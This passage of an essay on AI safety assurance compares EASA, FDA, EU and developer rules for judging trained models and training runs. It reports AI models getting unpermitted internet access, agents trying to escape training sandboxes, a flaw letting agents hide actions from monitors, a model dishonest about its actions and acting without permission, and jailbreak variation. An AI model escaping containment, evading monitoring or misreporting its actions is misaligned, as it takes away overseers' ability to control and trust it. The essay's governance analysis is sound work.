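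$$\|x' - x\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x') - f(x)\| < \varepsilon$$

This is a unit criterion, which the developer has to verify over all the conditions in which the model will operate. The developer also has to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm. An algorithm is stable if the model it produces doesn't change much when the training data change slightly. EASA mentions replaced data points, noise, labelling errors and random starting weights as possible disturbances.

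A training algorithm can meet the first objective and fail the second. Suppose two training runs produce two runway detectors. Each model is stable because its estimate of the runway's edge moves by less than a metre when the image gets slightly brighter, but the algorithm is unstable because the two models' estimates are five metres apart.

EASA also asks for evidence that the training process is reproducible, but a process that repeats exactly can still give widely different results when the random seed changes.

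The applicant proposes the metrics and the acceptable levels, and EASA does not prescribe a number of runs. An applicant who trained three models and found them similar would have shown 37% coverage at best. More runs would often be practical. If a small network trains in an hour, 59 runs take about two and a half days on one machine.

The concept paper is guidance and is not binding by itself. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI (notice of proposed amendment 2025-07).

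### Retrained medical devices

Makers of medical devices often want to retrain a model after it has reached hospitals. A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, US law has also allowed makers to describe intended changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission.

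In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA recommends that a plan for updating a device have three parts. The first describes the changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria that the maker sets beforehand. The third assesses the benefits and risks. If a retrained version fails its criteria, the maker records the failure and does not release that version.

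Suppose a device detects bleeding in brain scans, and the plan requires 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of cases. A retrained version catches 372 of 400 cases, or 93%. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so the lower limit is 93 − 1.645 × 1.3, or about 90.9%, and the version passes. If it caught 93% of 100 cases, the lower limit would be 88.8%, and it would fail.

The statistical confidence here accounts for which patients were in the test, not for how other training runs might have turned out. For most purposes that is enough, because although the FDA approves the retraining procedure in advance, every version that reaches patients has to pass its own test. Where the test measures the property well, this is a better safeguard than a claim about 95% of runs.

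When a developer retrains often, testing each new version separately is more likely to pass at least one that falls short of the requirement. If twelve successive versions all fall just short, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A testing plan could allow for this by making each test stricter.

The guidance is a set of recommendations, but the law behind the plans is binding. If a manufacturer makes a significant change outside an authorised plan and doesn't file a new submission, it may be selling the device illegally.

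### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as loss of human control or help with biological weapons. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, and providers that don't sign it must do so by other means. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these legal duties with fines since August 2026.

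Signatories to the Code define levels of risk, decide in advance which levels are acceptable, and include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which a developer needs to base a margin on past errors. But it gives no formula or minimum, so two signatories with the same test results could choose very different margins.

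The Code also allows providers to reuse evidence. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has gone through the full process, the provider can skip some of the work, including independent evaluation of the risk in question. To qualify, the new model must not raise materially different risk scenarios. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error, and there must be no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

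This is reasonable for capabilities that benchmarks measure well, but less so for safeguards. Chang and colleagues found that the most effective jailbreak often changes with a new pretraining run. So two models could have equal benchmark scores and no known relevant difference, yet need different attacks to expose their weaknesses. A provider could fix most of this problem by repeating the jailbreak search for every new pretraining run, even when it reuses the rest of the evidence.

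The requirements also depend on what counts as a new model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run, and counts the provider's later training on that base as part of the same model. The Code requires an updated report when there is reason to think the earlier justification no longer holds, for example because more post-training has changed the model's capabilities. If a repeated post-training run produces the same capabilities but a slightly higher rate of harmful answers, it might not be clear that an update is required unless the provider tests for that increase.

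California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act likewise lets developers decide much of what goes into the safety framework they must publish and follow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Californian and the European duties. Its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, to some it uses internally. They largely exclude checkpoints that are never put into use.

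### The highest score across snapshots

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a rule that resembles sampling several runs but uses snapshots of one model. Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several snapshots, and on a version without safeguards against harmful requests. For each test, it reported the highest score across the snapshots as an estimate of the most the model could do.

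Reporting the highest score from a run's snapshots guards against understating a dangerous capability. A model's score can fall late in training even though it still has the knowledge, for instance because it has learned to answer more cautiously. The highest score also tends to overstate the capability, because it picks up lucky results. Suppose five snapshots all have a true score of 0.78, each measurement has a standard error of 0.03, and the level that calls for attention is 0.80. Each snapshot has a 25% chance of reaching that level, but the chance that at least one does is 77%. Overstating a dangerous capability is a cautious error, but for a refusal rate, where a higher score suggests a safer model, the developer would have to report the lowest score instead.

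Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 on each of two long virology tasks as notable. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one, just above that threshold, and 0.872 on the other. It scored 0.59 on virology questions with images, well above the experts' average of 0.221. It scored below the level of concern on a test of whether it could design DNA that evades screening.

All the snapshots come from one training run, so they share a base model and much of their later training. Testing more snapshots shows how the capability develops within that run, but not whether another seed would have produced a more capable model. By the arithmetic for clean runs, a single run supports a claim of only 5% coverage. This limitation matters only if someone uses the result to predict the next run. It doesn't affect a decision about Opus 5 itself, because Anthropic tested the model it released. Anthropic generally bases its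 final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

Some of the evidence that lowered the assessment was more limited. Opus 5 roughly matched the earlier Claude Mythos 5 on the automated tests, but Anthropic judged it weaker at designing novel weapons, partly because of a 24-hour protein-design exercise. Mythos 5 did the exercise once and delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 did it twice, at different effort settings. One attempt produced 17 unranked designs, and the other produced none because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work.

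Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run these experiments at scale, and reported the same habit in other tasks. Still, three attempts are very few, and an early snapshot may be worse than the finished model. Reporting the highest score is meant to solve that problem. A consistent rule would require repeating the exercise on the release candidate before treating the result as reassuring.

Anthropic also left out trials with human participants, reasoning that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5. This comparison with a similar model is much like the one the EU Code permits.

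### A training run on hold

The rules so far mostly concern existing models, but in August 2026 OpenAI had to decide about a model that did not yet exist. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and used smaller training runs and evaluations to study model behaviour, check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment.

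OpenAI's stated reasons were its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. According to the newsletter thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman also told a journalist that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

This was a process criterion, since no checkpoint of the large run existed to test. How much OpenAI could learn from the smaller runs depends on their base models. If they used the same base model as the large run, they already contained whatever faults it has, and OpenAI had to extrapolate only over the amount of reinforcement learning. If they used smaller base models, OpenAI also had to assume that the behaviour carries over to a larger one. OpenAI did not say how many smaller runs there were or what result would keep the large run on hold.

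Under OpenAI's framework, a critical cyber capability halts development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this condition circular because OpenAI has never published the standard. Even if the company followed its procedure perfectly, outsiders would not know what the model had passed. Publishing the threshold before the result would answer this objection without revealing anything useful to an attacker, at least for most behavioural tests.

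A second pause, in September, had a different condition for ending. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents tried to break out of the training environment and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. This criterion applied to the security of the training environment, so it covered any checkpoint the run might produce, as long as the environment remained secure.

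That last condition is hard for a developer to verify on its own. Later in October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

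### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company said it was working towards full safety cases, but doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

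The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The training team argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate. Someone outside the team then writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the team has to respond. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. The run pauses automatically if an urgent safety alert goes unanswered for too long, and all related runs pause if someone finds a new problem that undermines the argument, such as a security flaw.

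This last rule addresses a common cause more clearly than anything else in the developers' procedures. The guidelines also include an analysis of earlier runs, which could supply a record of how far the runs differed. But they set no required number of runs and no share of runs that must behave acceptably, so the decision rests on the reviewers' judgement. The dissent and the vetoes protect against an overconfident team, but they don't measure how often a run of this kind goes wrong.

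By November, OpenAI had extended the idea to later stages. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires each model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI relies most on containment and monitoring during research, when evidence about the model's behaviour is weakest, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access.

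OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds a check during the run. Researchers count signs of misalignment at successive training steps and use the trend to help decide whether to continue. Like Anthropic's snapshots, these counts are repeated measurements of one run.

In the same post, OpenAI reports that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests were therefore too pessimistic about this behaviour, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in use, which supports using such tests to rank models. However, OpenAI studied only one kind of behaviour, and tests of another could be too optimistic.

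Outside assessors may make these arguments easier to trust. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months examining claims such as that training did not reward a model for subverting its developers. They will have access to training data and checkpoints, which are not available in tests of a finished model. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

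### A rejected model and its base

Also in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the newer model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

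The unit criterion worked as intended, since OpenAI did not release the model that failed it. But one failure is weak evidence of how often the recipe fails, because it could occur whether failures are common or rare.

OpenAI hopes to keep the base model and build later models on it with further reinforcement learning. Whether that is wise depends on where the fault came from. If a checkpoint's safety property is $\delta$ worse than the recipe's mean, and both training stages vary along bell curves, the next checkpoint on the same base model will on average be

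$$\rho\,\delta$$

worse than the mean, where $\rho$ is the base model's share of the variance. In the invented example, with a mean attack success rate of 10%, suppose a checkpoint has a true rate of 22%. With the $\rho$ of 0.63 from Chang and colleagues' small models, a repeat of post-training on the same base would average 10 + 0.63 × 12, or 17.6%. A repeat on a new base would average 10%.

Nobody has published a comparable $\rho$ for deception or exceeding permission, and OpenAI would presumably change the later training rather than repeat it. Reinforcement learning is a likely source of these two faults, since it rewards models for finishing tasks. Keeping the base is therefore a sensible bet, given what pretraining costs. But the next model's safety case should count GPT-6.1 as evidence about that base. If several attempts to train a model from it fail before one passes, the reviewers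 need to know about all of them.

### Capability thresholds as triggers

According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has since proposed that developers across the industry show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does. OpenAI left open who would enforce the requirement.

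Perplexity takes little compute to measure and tends to improve as models grow, so it could be used to flag a large step in capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also calculated from the same prediction error that training reduces, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments that error did not indicate which runs had learned the intended behaviour. A rerun with the same perplexity but worse safety behaviour would not cross any perplexity threshold. A perplexity trigger therefore needs to be paired with a second trigger that applies to any new pretraining run that will replace a deployed model.

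InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. A delay gives researchers time to gather evidence but doesn't set a standard for what that evidence must show.

### Arguing from the whole life of a system

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise how AI researchers have used safety cases. They say that safety engineers start a safety case when development starts and update it until the system goes out of service, whereas most AI safety cases are made only at release and rest on the developer having tested the system and found nothing wrong. In their view, no other safety-critical industry would accept this. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its design that reduce the chance of harm, and test results are one part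 of the argument for its safety.

They also object to splitting the argument into pieces, such as a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the others. They warn of "paper safety", where a document merely confirms what its developer had already decided.

The criticism applies to some of its targets more than others. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues ask developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they count design, training and fine-tuning as development. Feakins and colleagues accept that the paper discusses earlier stages, but only briefly. They also quote Clymer and colleagues, whose framework focuses on deployment, as saying that developers could adapt it to decide whether to continue training. OpenAI's September guidelines partly meet the critics' demands, since the argument must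 exist before the run continues and lapses when a new flaw undermines it.

A harder difficulty is that AI developers often cannot predict what a given data filter will do to the finished model, whereas engine designers know why a stronger blade survives a bird strike. Developers can record that they filtered the data carefully and checked the reward models, but they need trained models to show what those decisions produce. The two kinds of evidence support each other, and Feakins and colleagues' approach would be stronger if it included results from repeated runs.

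They would probably resist a single numerical rule, such as 95% coverage for every AI system. They object to turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because safety cases come from a tradition in which the regulator sets a goal and the developer justifies its way of meeting it. The developer could instead propose a coverage and confidence for each property and defend them in the safety case.

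### Who states a coverage

| Rule | What has to pass | Variation it takes into account | What triggers a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's objectives | A frozen model, with an analysis of its learning algorithm | Small changes in inputs and training data, possibly starting weights | A new model submitted for approval |
| FDA change control plan | Each retrained version | Patients in the test data | Each update under the plan |
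| EU Code of Practice | A model, from its pretraining run onwards | Errors in the assessment, through the safety margin | Release, or grounds to doubt the earlier assessment |
| Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 | The release candidate | Snapshots of one run and repeated attempts | A new model |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | One training run and its safeguards | Earlier runs and changes during the run | Starting or continuing a frontier run, or a new flaw |

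None of these rules specifies what share of training runs must meet the criteria, so none can specify with what confidence this must be shown. An FDA plan can include a confidence level, but it applies to the performance of one version. Only EASA's objective on learning algorithms directly concerns how much the model changes when training is repeated, and it lets the applicant decide how much change is acceptable.

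The nuclear 95/95 rule and the strength values for aircraft materials state both figures, but the analysts who use them can afford to run 59 simulations or break 18 specimens. Requiring 59 pretraining runs of a frontier model would effectively ban it. A regulator could instead ask developers to report, at almost no cost, how many pretraining and post-training runs they tested for each claim, how many failed, and which shared a base model. Readers could then work out what coverage the evidence supports, even where no rule sets a minimum.
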